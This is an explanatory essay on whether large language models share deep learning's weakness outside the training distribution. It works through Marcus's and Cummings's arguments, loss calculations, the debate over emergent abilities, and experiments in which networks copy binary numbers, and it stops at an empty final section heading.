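# Do large language models differ in kind from other deep learning systems, and do they share the same limit outside their training data?

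## What is the argument that language models inherit the limits of deep learning?

A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then usually train it further to follow instructions or solve problems. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Deep learning, the technique behind LLMs, is older than they are and has many other uses, such as labeling photographs, transcribing speech and detecting pedestrians in a self-driving car's camera images. A well-known weakness of deep learning systems is that they can do very well on material like their training data but fail badly on unusual inputs.

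Some critics conclude that language models must share the weakness of other deep learning systems outside their training data, since they come from the same kind of training. They also consider claims of reasoning and common sense in these models overblown. The argument has separate parts, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, pass through layers of simple units and come out as an answer. In *Deep Learning*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) explains training with the example of handwritten digits. The network receives an image of a 2, and the training program has the label "2". The weights start at random values, so the first answers are useless. The program measures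 the error, which is the gap between the network's answer and the label. It then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error (back-propagation) and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it (gradient descent). After repeating this with enough images, the network labels most of them correctly without anyone having written a rule for what a 2 looks like.

Deep learning applies this procedure to a network of many layers. The image classifier that started the current boom in 2012 had 60 million weights, and its makers trained it on about a million pictures in roughly a thousand categories.

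An LLM's training text supplies its own labels. The network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every candidate for the next piece; the correct answer is the piece that really came next. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct piece. At p = 0.5 the error is about 0.7, and at p = 0.01 it is about 4.6. Training then proceeds as in the digit example. Jeffrey Elman published an early version in 1990, a small network that predicted the next word of simple sentences, and he read its outputs as the relative probabilities of the possible continuations. Marcus (1998) criticized that network in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, so the dispute over next-word predictors dates back to at least the 1990s.

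### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually treat training examples as draws from a *training distribution*, which makes some inputs common, some rare and some nearly impossible. If a driver-assistance system learned from road images, a new photograph of a lorry upright in its lane could easily have come from the same distribution, even though no camera has recorded that exact scene before. A photograph of a double trailer lying on its side across the road is much less likely to have come from it. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus quotes the computer scientist Phil Koopman on a crash of this sort. Koopman explained that the system had no training pictures of an overturned double trailer and that the trailer's lights were in unusual positions. A person would have seen that something big was in the way.

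The overturned trailer is an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input, which means the training distribution would never or almost never produce it. *Distribution shift* is a broader term that covers any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use.

With text, it is harder to see where the training data ends. *生成AIはなぜ単純な質問を間違えるのか* (Mynavi News, 2026) quotes at length from a deep learning textbook by François Chollet and Matthew Watson. They recall that for some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilograms of steel weighed the same as one kilogram of feathers. They attribute the error to the old trick question about one kilogram of each, which appears all over the internet. The altered question uses only ordinary words and a child can answer it, but it is rare in the training text and closely resembles a question that is very common there.

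Training alone does not determine what a network does with a rare input. Suppose a learner sees 2 paired with 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8. Most people would then pair 7 with 7. But the rule "keep even numbers as they are and subtract one from odd numbers" fits all four pairs just as well, and it gives 6. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one solution over another when both fit the training data equally well. The example comes from Marcus's 1998 paper, where he adds that no learner is free of such a bias. Problems arise when a network's bias differs from ours and the examples we happened to give it didn't reveal the difference.

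### The argument in four steps

1. Developers train LLMs on the same principles as other deep learning systems.
2. Deep learning systems fail when their inputs stop resembling their training data.
3. LLMs will therefore fail when their inputs stop resembling their training data.
4. So nobody can rely on an LLM's apparent reasoning or common sense in a new situation.

The inference from other systems to LLMs works only if the shared principles cause the failures. If image classifiers instead fail on odd pictures because a million photographs cover so little of what a camera might capture, a system with far broader data might do much better with the same method. The argument's last step also has a gap, because a situation can be new to the person who describes it to a chatbot but ordinary relative to the text the model learned from. Whether a situation seems new to a person is therefore a poor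 guide to whether it falls outside the model's training data.

Missy Cummings put the argument to a wide audience in 2023, just after serving as senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator. Her article in IEEE Spectrum, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, mainly argued for regulation. She complained that people in government and industry did not understand that the AI in cars is "based on the same principles as ChatGPT". In her account, both kinds of system use statistics to guess what comes next, whether a word or a steering input. After reviewing a series of robotaxi accidents and stoppages, she concluded that neural networks struggle even with basic operations "when the world does not match their training data". She extended this conclusion to language models in a single sentence, saying the same would be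 true of them. In her view, all these systems lack judgment in the face of uncertainty.

Nearly all of her evidence comes from automated driving. Her evidence about language models is that reordering the words in a prompt changes the reply. This is easy to confirm, but two different replies can both be right, and a reordered prompt need not be far from the training data. The article's claim about LLMs is therefore a prediction based on an analogy. Part of that prediction is hard to dispute, because a language model cannot learn about a new phenomenon from training until the phenomenon appears in the data.

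By September 2026 Cummings was making a somewhat different objection. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she objects that an LLM can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and that systems with so much uncertainty should not control weapons or nuclear reactors. This concern does not depend on unfamiliar inputs, because the answers can vary even when the question is familiar.

### Must fail, or may fail

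Two claims of different strength go under the name of this argument, and Cummings's article contains both.

The strong version of the argument is that systems that learn this way cannot avoid failing outside their training distribution. Chollet and Watson hold something close to this view. In the passages that Mynavi News quotes, they write that an LLM's success on a problem depends entirely on the problem's familiarity, not its complexity, so the model fails on novel problems however simple they are. They argue that larger models and more data do not help because the model still only fits a static curve to its data.

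The moderate version of the argument is that systems are more likely to fail outside their training distribution, and that nobody can say in advance where. Cummings defends this version when she writes that developers cannot model every possibility, so the ways a system can fail are extremely hard to predict.

The strong and moderate versions need different evidence. One solid success on inputs that are really outside the training distribution would refute the strong version, but no number of failures could prove it, since the next system might succeed. The moderate version claims only that errors become more common as inputs become less familiar, so it is compatible with any number of successes as long as that trend holds.

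The moderate version is also enough for most of what Cummings wants. A regulator can reject a reactor controller because it might fail unpredictably, without proof that it must fail. But the moderate version supports a weaker conclusion about reasoning, because a model could genuinely reason and still do so unreliably.

### Marcus's version, 1998 to 2026

Marcus has defended versions of this argument for twenty-eight years. In 1998 he argued against *eliminative connectionism*, the view that networks of simple units can explain human thought without symbols or rules. A rule in his sense applies to a variable. For example, the rule "past tense = stem + *-ed*" applies to any stem. Such a rule lets English speakers understand Steven Pinker's example, that Yeltsin "outgorbacheved" Gorbachev, the first time they encounter the verb. Marcus argued that the popular networks of the time could not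 learn rules that general.

He described each input as a list of yes-or-no features. An input lies inside the *training space* if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, even when the combination is new. If the training inputs are [1 0 1] and [0 1 1], then [1 1 1] lies inside the space, but [1 1 0] lies outside it because the last feature was never 0. Generalising inside the space is informally called *interpolation*, and generalising beyond it is called *extrapolation*. He claimed that these networks cannot extend a rule to arbitrary new items beyond the space. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann, he recalled that one of his demonstrations was a network that learned to copy even numbers but failed on odd ones.

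This strong version of the argument covers fewer cases than it seems to. New combinations of familiar features count as inside the training space, although a training distribution may never produce them. Marcus himself pointed out that what counts as outside also depends on how the input is encoded. Elman's network had a separate input unit for each word, so any new word was outside the training space. Today's LLMs split text into fragments, so they process "outgorbacheved" as a new sequence of familiar fragments. Applying the 1998 result to LLMs needs a separate argument, because a shared origin in earlier neural networks isn't enough to show that it carries over.

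In 2018 Marcus extended the criticism to deep learning as a whole. He wrote that good generalisation usually takes a large amount of data and test cases similar to the training cases. He cited an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang in which adding distracting sentences to the passages of a reading test cut the mean accuracy of sixteen models from 75% to 36%. He also complained that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition, whereas a person told that a *schmister* is a sister over 10 and under 21 can use the word immediately. That complaint is weaker now, since LLMs routinely pick up a new word from a definition in the prompt. Marcus also conceded that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, a concession that matters more today than it did in 2018.

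Marcus's later statements differ in strength. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed a model with two billion weights, trained on 50 million records of arithmetic. He argued that it still had not learned multiplication, because getting some products right is not enough when a procedure exists that gets them all right. In *This one important fact*, he extended his argument from driverless cars to generative AI, and wrote that its techniques "will fail" far enough from the trained examples. He was milder in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, which discusses a 2025 paper by Apple researchers about puzzles. He wrote that the generalisations of neural networks "tend to break down" outside the training distribution, and admitted that many people fail the harder puzzles too.

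The phrase "far enough" makes the strong version of the claim very hard to refute unless someone fixes a measure of distance before the test. If a model succeeds on a strange problem, a defender can always reply that the problem was not strange enough.

During 2026 Marcus had to account for considerable success by LLMs. His April article *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* still listed planning, reasoning and generalisation as persistent weaknesses of LLMs, and recommended *neurosymbolic* hybrids, which join neural networks to the explicit rules of classical AI. After OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) allowed that it looked like a genuine advance. Astra had written itself compact symbolic descriptions of how unfamiliar puzzle environments worked as it went through them, and Marcus took this as vindication of his long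 campaign for symbols. He added that the robustness of this ability is "THE key question". *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that he went further in November, saying that since late 2023 the companies have been surrounding their models with conventional programming and that none of them wants to admit it.

This defence is awkward because Marcus argued in 1998 that networks of that class could represent rules but could not learn them from examples. If Astra learned to handle symbols through training, that supports the case for symbols but counts against his prediction about training, once someone extends it to LLMs. If conventional software around the model handles the symbols, both claims could still be true. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, says this software (the *harness*) manages permissions, tools and memory without understanding the subject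 at hand, and that the expertise comes from the model. This makes it harder to credit the harness with the reasoning. But Marcus has a point that little is known about how Astra works, so nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence whether the model or the harness is responsible.

### The replies, and what "in kind" means

Defenders of language models have three main replies. Some accept that these models work on the same principles as other deep learning systems, but argue that a model trained on a large part of the public internet will meet far fewer unfamiliar inputs than a classifier trained on a million photographs. Others argue that training can produce general procedures, which work on unfamiliar inputs because they don't depend on the particular inputs seen in training. Still others say that recent results have refuted the prediction.

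Some direct evidence for general procedures comes from inside the models. The Insider's *Нейросети сами научились определять роли членов предложения для «понимания» текста* describes a preprint from Yale, Johns Hopkins, New York University and Microsoft Research. The researchers hypothesized that LLMs store each word together with its role in the sentence, wrote a formula for this encoding, and substituted its output for the models' own internal representations. The results supported the hypothesis in all seven LLMs they tested. The formula also worked for word-role pairings they had not used to fit it, which they interpret as a sign that the models bind words to roles by uniform rules. They think the models approximate a symbolic system, which falls short of the exact rules Marcus had in mind.

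Defenders now most readily cite a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after working on it with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities around Lean, a programming language for checking proofs step by step, have verified it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) does not contest the achievement, which he calls "truly, genuinely amazing", but objects that it took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Alpöge gave Claude the larger share of the credit, according to Singal in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*.

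No model could have copied this proof from its training data, because nobody had one. This is evidence against the view that LLMs only repeat what they have seen. It may not refute the strong version of the argument, because a very long proof might consist of familiar steps in an unfamiliar order, with a human choosing the direction. Each step could then lie well within the training distribution.

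Part of the disagreement arises because *difference in kind* can mean a difference in learning principle, in the mechanism learned, or in range of behaviour. Two networks could go through the same training on the earlier pairs 2–2, 4–4, 6–6 and 8–8, and one could end up storing four separate answers while the other copies whatever number comes in. They would share a learning principle, since the same procedure adjusted the weights of both, but they would have learned different mechanisms. They would also differ in range of behaviour, but this would show only when they were tested on a number outside the training data, such as 7.

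Cummings says that cars and chatbots rest on the same principles, meaning the same learning principle, but her conclusion is about range of behaviour. To reach it, she also needs the mechanisms to be alike, and her article offers no evidence for that beyond the shared training. The reply from general procedures challenges this assumption. The reply from data doesn't have to, because broader training should produce a much wider range of behaviour even if the mechanisms are alike. The Riemann proof is evidence about range, and it is compatible with more than one account of the mechanism inside Claude.

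## Do language models work on the same principles as other deep learning systems?

The first step of the argument is the claim that developers train LLMs on the same principles as other deep learning systems. The table compares an image classifier, a neural network for driving, and an LLM in its first stage of training, when it learns to predict text.

| Part | Image classifier | Driving model | Language model |
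|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixels of a photograph | Camera images, often with radar and lidar (laser ranging) | Text, cut into fragments called tokens |
| Network | Many layers of weights | Many layers of weights | Many layers of weights |
| Prediction | A probability for each category | Nearby objects, their movements, a path for the car | A probability for each possible next token |
| Loss (measure of error) | −log p of the correct category | −log p for categories, often squared distance for positions | −log p of the token that came next |
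| Adjustment of weights | Gradient descent | Gradient descent | Gradient descent |
| Source of correct answers | People who label pictures | People, labeling software, recordings of real driving | The text itself |

### The same formula for pictures and words

The classifier and the LLM both end by giving each candidate answer a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Training then reduces a quantity called the cross-entropy:

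L = −Σ q(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over all candidates v, where p(v) is the network's probability for v and q(v) is the correct probability. A training example usually has one correct answer, so q is 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest, and the sum reduces to −log p(correct answer). *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives this loss for classifiers, and *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gives it for language models.

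Suppose a text begins "She poured the tea into the" and only three words could follow. The network gives *cup* a score of 2, *pot* a score of 1 and *river* a score of 0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the next word is *cup*, the loss is −log 0.665, or about 0.41. The loss is about 1.41 if the next word is *pot* and 2.41 if it is *river*.

Gradient descent uses the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes. With softmax and cross-entropy, this slope is p − q, which is −0.335 for *cup*, 0.245 for *pot* and 0.090 for *river*. Subtracting each slope from its score gives new scores of 2.335, 0.755 and −0.090. The probability of *cup* rises to 0.77 and the loss falls to 0.26. A real training program can't set the scores directly, so it uses back-propagation to adjust the weights that produce them.

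The input could be a photograph of a cup instead of the sentence, and the outputs could be three categories with the same names as the three words. If the network gives the same scores, every number in the calculation stays the same.

People rarely disagree about a photograph of a cup, but a sentence can continue in several ways. If 70% of matching texts continue with *cup*, 20% with *pot* and 10% with *river*, the network minimizes its average loss by outputting exactly those percentages, and that minimum is 0.80 rather than zero. An image classifier also learns to spread its probability if labelers disagree about blurry pictures, so this difference in results comes from the data.

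The squared distance in the driving column is also closely related to −log p. If the correct position equals the network's prediction plus bell-shaped random noise, −log p is the squared distance between the predicted and correct positions, apart from constants.

### What is different about training a language model

In an LLM's training text, each token after the first serves as the label for the tokens before it, so a document of 1,000 tokens gives 999 training examples without human labeling. The loss is calculated the same way whether the labels come from the text or from people, so the learning principle is the same. But taking labels from the text allows far more training examples, which affects what the network learns.

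The breadth of the data has a similar effect. The 2012 image classifier was trained to separate about a thousand categories, while an LLM is trained to reduce its error on recipes, court judgments and computer programs with a single set of weights. A pattern that helps with many kinds of text can reduce the error more than one that helps with only a few.

Almost all LLMs use a network called a transformer. For each token, it calculates how much weight to give each earlier token and mixes their information in those proportions, an operation called *attention*. Attention can give a large weight to a word from much earlier in the prompt, although Cummings writes that language models rely heavily on recent words. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images in 2012, instead apply small filters to neighboring pixels. The two designs have different inductive biases, so they may learn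 different things from the same data, but gradient descent trains both. Transformers also work on images. Wilson reports that after training they can handle a shifted picture even more consistently than convolutional networks, which engineers built for that purpose.

Further training partly changes the learning principle. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies, and developers use these preferences to reward some replies over others. In other forms of reinforcement learning, a program may supply the reward, for example by checking the answer to a math problem. The simplest version of reinforcement learning minimizes −R log p, where p is the probability the model gave to its own output and R is the reward. With R = 1, this looks like the loss for ordinary next-token training. But because the model generated the output itself, training can make answers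 more likely even if they appear in no training text.

Cummings's comparison of ChatGPT to the AI in cars, which she said work on "the same principles", leaves out the reinforcement learning from human feedback that was already part of ChatGPT's training. But reinforcement learning doesn't set LLMs apart from the AI in cars, because the robotaxi company Waymo uses it too. Waymo explains in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it trains its driving system with rewards and penalties in a simulator.

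Tools such as web search or a calculator don't change a model's weights while it is running, so they affect neither the learning principle nor what the model has already learned. They can still greatly extend what the whole system can do.

The first step of the argument is therefore correct for next-token training but needs a qualification for the later stages. But the principle is general enough to cover both a network that reads handwriting and one that writes software, so sharing it is little evidence that two systems have similar abilities.

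### Archives and hand-written code

A language model answers by passing the prompt through its fixed weights, which produce scores like those in the tea example. The developers could delete all the training text after training and the model would still work. Cummings writes in IEEE Spectrum that an LLM guesses the next words "by consulting an archive assembled during training", which is a common misconception.

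An archive of stored continuations couldn't cover all possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of just ten tokens. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones still far outnumber those any training set could contain. The archive picture is partly true, because LLMs can recite well-known passages word for word, and a chatbot with a search tool does look things up. But it makes the critics' conclusion seem easier to reach than it is, because an archive has no answer to a question outside its contents, while a calculation still produces one that may or may not be good.

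The claim that the AI "that runs vehicles" in 2023 was the same sort of thing as ChatGPT is also loose, because driving software at the time typically combined neural networks with hand-written code. Waymo writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that the industry once relied on specialized modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for tracking cars. Many of those modules were neural networks, but hand-written rules often connected them and helped plan the car's path.

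Cummings's own article supports this, since she attributes several crashes to human errors in coding. She also describes a Cruise robotaxi that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Cruise said a faulty model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus, and had rejected lidar data that correctly detected the bus. When a system combines trained networks with hand-written code, a crash can come from either one or from the connection between them. Unless we know which it was, we can't learn much from the crash about neural networks in general, let alone LLMs.

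### Driving systems with a language model inside

Since 2023, driving systems have become more like language models. *EMMA* (2024) describes an experimental Waymo model built on Gemini, Google's *multimodal* language model, which accepts images as well as text. EMMA treats driving as a series of questions about camera images and writes its answers, including the car's planned path, as plain text, so a model like this can learn where to drive using the next-token loss. EMMA matched or beat the best existing systems on several driving benchmarks.

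Waymo's robotaxis have a more complicated design. One part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another is a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text. Waymo trained it using Gemini and then adapted it with its own driving data. Both parts feed into a third, which predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. *ML at Waymo*, by the head of the company's machine learning platform (Tsui, 2026), lists text prompts among the system's inputs and written rationales among its internal signals. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate it.

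The language model has a limited role in this system. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane beside it is clear, and the VLM can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. But Waymo says VLMs are too slow for real-time control and don't have enough spatial awareness on their own. A separate safety system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

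This makes Cummings's comparison more accurate than it was in 2023, but it also complicates her conclusion. Waymo says the VLM helps its cars in situations "far outside" their standard training data, so its engineers are using a language model to fix a weakness that language models supposedly share. Waymo gives no figures for how much the VLM helps, and it has a commercial interest in claiming that it does. Still, the design makes sense if Gemini learned about burning vehicles from its much broader training data.

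### Is deep learning itself unusual?

Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, takes the case for continuity further. He argues that even the famous oddities of deep learning aren't peculiar to neural networks. His paper covers three of them:

- *Overparametrization:* a network can have more weights than training examples and still do well on new examples. The 2012 classifier had dozens of weights for every training picture. Many LLMs, Wilson notes, are not overparametrized.
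- *Benign overfitting:* a network can fit completely random labels, yet the same network generalises well when the labels are real.
- *Double descent:* as networks get larger, their error on new examples can fall, rise, and then fall again.

Wilson reproduces this behavior with much simpler models. In one example, he fits data with a polynomial with powers up to x¹⁵⁰. He adds a penalty, Σ γʲwⱼ², to the usual loss, where wⱼ is the weight on xʲ and γ is greater than 1. This penalizes weights on higher powers more heavily, so the curve uses those powers only when the data require it. The curve stays simple for simple data but can still pass through every point of pure noise. Wilson calls this preference a *soft inductive bias* because it favors simple solutions without ruling out complicated ones. He also shows double descent in a linear model and traces the phenomenon back to at least 1989.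 In his view, decades-old mathematical bounds on generalisation already account for all of this.

The paper compares neural networks with other kinds of models, so it supports the first step of the argument only indirectly. If even a polynomial can generalise for the same reasons as a neural network, it would be surprising if LLMs worked on a principle of their own. But the paper gives critics little support, because Wilson explains why very flexible models succeed, and most of his examples concern new data of the same kind as the training data.

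He also grants that neural networks have some relatively distinctive properties, including *representation learning*. Many other models compute a weighted sum of fixed features of the input, f(x) = wᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features and w holds their weights. A neural network learns the features as well, so f(x) = wᵀφ(x, v), where v is a further set of learned weights. For example, two photographs of faces turned at the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network trained to estimate the angle can learn to represent them similarly. Wilson says this makes extrapolation possible, which the strong version of the critics' argument rules out. He says a network can accurately estimate a 60-degree rotation after training only on distant angles.

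Another feature is *mode connectivity*. If researchers train the same network twice from different starting weights, they can usually find a path between the two sets of final weights along which the training loss stays close to zero. This has little bearing on whether LLMs differ from image classifiers.

The most relevant feature is what Wilson calls relative universality. LLMs trained to complete text can forecast numerical series about as well as some models built for forecasting, without changing their weights. He considers the breadth of this in-context learning in transformers unprecedented. LLMs therefore differ greatly from other deep learning systems in their range of behavior, but this difference arose without a new learning principle.

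### Can a difference of degree become a difference in kind?

Some researchers think that size alone can set LLMs apart from smaller systems. The physicist Philip Anderson argued in 1972 that large systems can have properties that nobody could predict from their parts. Wei, Tay and colleagues applied this idea to LLMs in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

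Their examples include arithmetic. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, when performance jumped. Another example is judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance, and its makers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion weights and no major change to the design, so a model's failure shouldn't be taken as proof of what its learning principle can't do.

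Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has five digits, the model gets each digit right with probability p, and the errors are independent. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The model improves steadily at single digits, but a score with no partial credit makes it look as if an ability has suddenly appeared.

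In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that the scoring rule can make a language model's abilities seem to jump suddenly with scale. They tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family's arithmetic, and the jump largely disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. In BIG-Bench, a large set of language model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also produced similar jumps in image networks by choosing suitable scoring rules, although they knew of no earlier reports of such jumps in vision. A sudden rise in a test score is therefore poor evidence that LLMs differ in kind from image classifiers.

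Wei and colleagues had already found that cross-entropy loss can improve smoothly while accuracy stays flat, but they didn't think scoring explained everything. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) agree in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They point out that counting wrong tokens can be too generous. If a model outputs 2724 for 4237 + 5487, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also describe work by Du and colleagues, who still found jumps with scoring rules that give credit for partial confidence. In their study, performance on some tests stayed near chance until the model's training loss fell below a threshold, whatever the model's size. By contrast, Sun and Wang examined thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp jumps on any of them.

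Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a way to reconcile these results in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, even though models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which controls chance details of training such as the starting weights. The proportion of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model of each size might see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck. The two groups also appeared with a continuous measure of error, so the split wasn't just an effect of scoring.

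The researchers found a similar split when they randomly reset part of a real LLM with half a billion weights and retrained it 80 times. That result is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the failing models mostly hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The addition result matters more for the critics' argument, because the models had the same design, data and loss, yet only some could handle numbers longer than any in their training. A shared learning principle is therefore not enough to determine whether even such similar models behave alike on unfamiliar inputs, let alone an LLM and an image classifier.

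Researchers still disagreed in late 2026 about whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the question as contested, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says individual abilities can change sharply even as average loss falls smoothly. The survey by Berti and colleagues recommends looking for a change in the model's internal mechanism instead of arguing over the shape of a score curve.

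*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of small open LLMs, using models with 14 million to 410 million weights and ten random seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The ability to do this appeared abruptly and at a different point in training for each seed, though larger models acquired it earlier on average. At the same moment, some of the model's attention patterns changed from nearly uniform to ones suited to copying earlier items.

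To test whether the attention patterns caused the improvement, the researchers copied patterns from just after the jump into the version of the model saved just before it. This restored most of the missing performance. They saw similar sudden learning in transformers trained on rows of zeros and ones, so this kind of learning doesn't depend on language. In the Pythia models, the mechanism changed within a thousand training steps, while the loss function and gradient descent stayed the same.

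## Why does fitting the training data leave behaviour elsewhere undetermined?

In the addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the training examples evidently did not determine the answers to longer sums. The same thing happens in much simpler networks, including one small enough that we can follow every weight.

### A network that never sees a final 1

In 1998 Marcus trained networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 of them copied them without trouble. When he trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, the network failed on odd ones and changed the last digit of 1111111111 to 0. Varying the learning rate, the order of the examples, and the number of hidden units and layers (those between input and output) didn't help. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter from a later book by Marcus, describes a four-digit version in which the network generally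 turns 1111 into 1110.

A network with no hidden units is enough to show why. It calculates a score for the last output digit:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b

The input digits are x₁ to x₄, the weights are w₁ to w₄, and b is an adjustable constant. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score s into a probability p that the last digit is 1, and the network writes 1 if p is above 0.5. If the loss is −log of the probability the network gives the correct digit, its slope for weight wᵢ is (p − t)xᵢ, where t is the correct last digit. The factor p − t is the same difference as p − q in the tea example, here multiplied by the input.

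Every even number has x₄ = 0, so the slope for w₄ is always 0 and gradient descent never changes that weight. The correct last digit is also always 0, so training lowers the rest of the score until p is close to 0 for every example.

Suppose w₄ started at 0.1, and the rest of the score comes to −5 when the first three digits are 1. For the input 1111, s is then −4.9 and p is about 0.007, so the network writes 0. It would write 1 only if w₄ were above 5. The other three output digits are correct because the training data included both values of each.

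Hidden layers don't solve this problem. Back-propagation adjusts the weights into each output unit using that unit's own error, so three units can learn to copy without the fourth learning anything from them. Marcus calls this *training independence*. He also gave a network experience with final 1s by training it to invert all sixteen four-digit binary numbers, so that 1110 became 0001. The same network learned to copy the even numbers, with an extra input indicating the task, but it still couldn't copy 1111.

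Marcus considers the network's answer, 1110, a reasonable inference from the data because no correct output in training ended in 1, although people make a different inference.

### Two rules that fit equally well

Call the rule people infer *copy*, and the rule the network learns *zero-last*: copy the first three digits, then write 0.

| Input | Copy | Zero-last | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
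| 0110 | 0110 | 0110 | Yes |
| 1010 | 1010 | 1010 | Yes |
| 0111 | 0111 | 0110 | No |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 | No |

Both rules give the right answer for all eight even numbers, but their answers differ on all eight odd ones. No amount of training on even numbers can distinguish between them.

A rule that fits the training data can assign any of sixteen outputs to each of the eight odd numbers, so about 4.3 billion rules (16⁸) fit. Exactly one in sixteen of them gives any particular output for 1111. Averaged over all these rules, a learner therefore gets one sixteenth of the odd numbers right, whatever method it uses. In the 1990s, the computer scientist David Wolpert proved general results of this kind, now called no-free-lunch theorems.

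In practice nobody picks rules at random from such a list, so a learner can do much better than one in sixteen if it tends to prefer the kinds of rules that hold in the real world. Bayes's theorem gives the role of this preference exactly. If two rules give the training data the same probability, then

P(copy | data) / P(zero-last | data) = P(copy) / P(zero-last)

If a learner assigns copy a thousand times the probability of another rule before training, and both rules fit the training data equally well, training leaves that ratio unchanged. This prior preference is the learner's inductive bias.

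### Changing the answer without changing the data

Suppose all four positions share the same weights, so that each output digit depends on its own input digit in the same way. Training on the first three positions produces weights that copy a digit. The network applies those same weights to the last position, so it can no longer learn zero-last.

Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, tested this by training two networks without hidden units to copy the sixteen even five-digit binary numbers. Over 100 runs, both networks copied every even number correctly. On the odd numbers, the network with shared weights got 100% right, while the one with separate weights averaged 12%, probably from runs where its untrained weight started high enough. The shared-weight network can compute fewer functions, but it generalises better because the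 functions it can't compute include those that copy even numbers correctly and odd numbers incorrectly.

Weight sharing is the central idea of convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across an image so that they can recognise a dog in any corner. The design dates from 1980, long before Marcus set his challenge. Mitchell and Bowers also used weight sharing for a test Marcus had given seven-month-old infants, which involves telling sequences like "ga ti ga" from sequences like "ga ti ti". Their network could tell them apart even with words that never appeared in training.

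Marcus's proof applies to networks that train each connection weight independently, so these results don't contradict it. But they limit its relevance to LLMs, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text. A transformer that learned to copy a token at one position could use those weights at another. It would still have trouble with a token that never occurred in training, because the numbers that represent that token would be untrained.

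Even the encoding of the digits can change the result. In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) kept the separate weights but swapped the codes for the two digits, so that 0 stood for 1 and 1 stood for 0. The last input and the correct last output were then always 1 in training, so the network learned a weight of 1 between them. When an odd number set that input to 0, the output also became 0, which was now the code for the digit 1. The mean squared error on odd numbers fell from 0.99 to about 0.00001. Mitchell and colleagues call this "at best a cheap hack", since it would fail if two digits never varied in training. But the result shows that the network's failure depended partly on an arbitrary choice of encoding.

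They found a similar effect in language. If sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. A network trained to judge pairs of sentences recognised 86% of the contradictions in a test set, but only 78% when the researchers swapped the sentences in each pair. When they built the symmetry into the network's design, it recognised 86% in the original order and 85% in reverse. Both versions had the same training data and differed only in their bias.

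### What theory guarantees for familiar inputs

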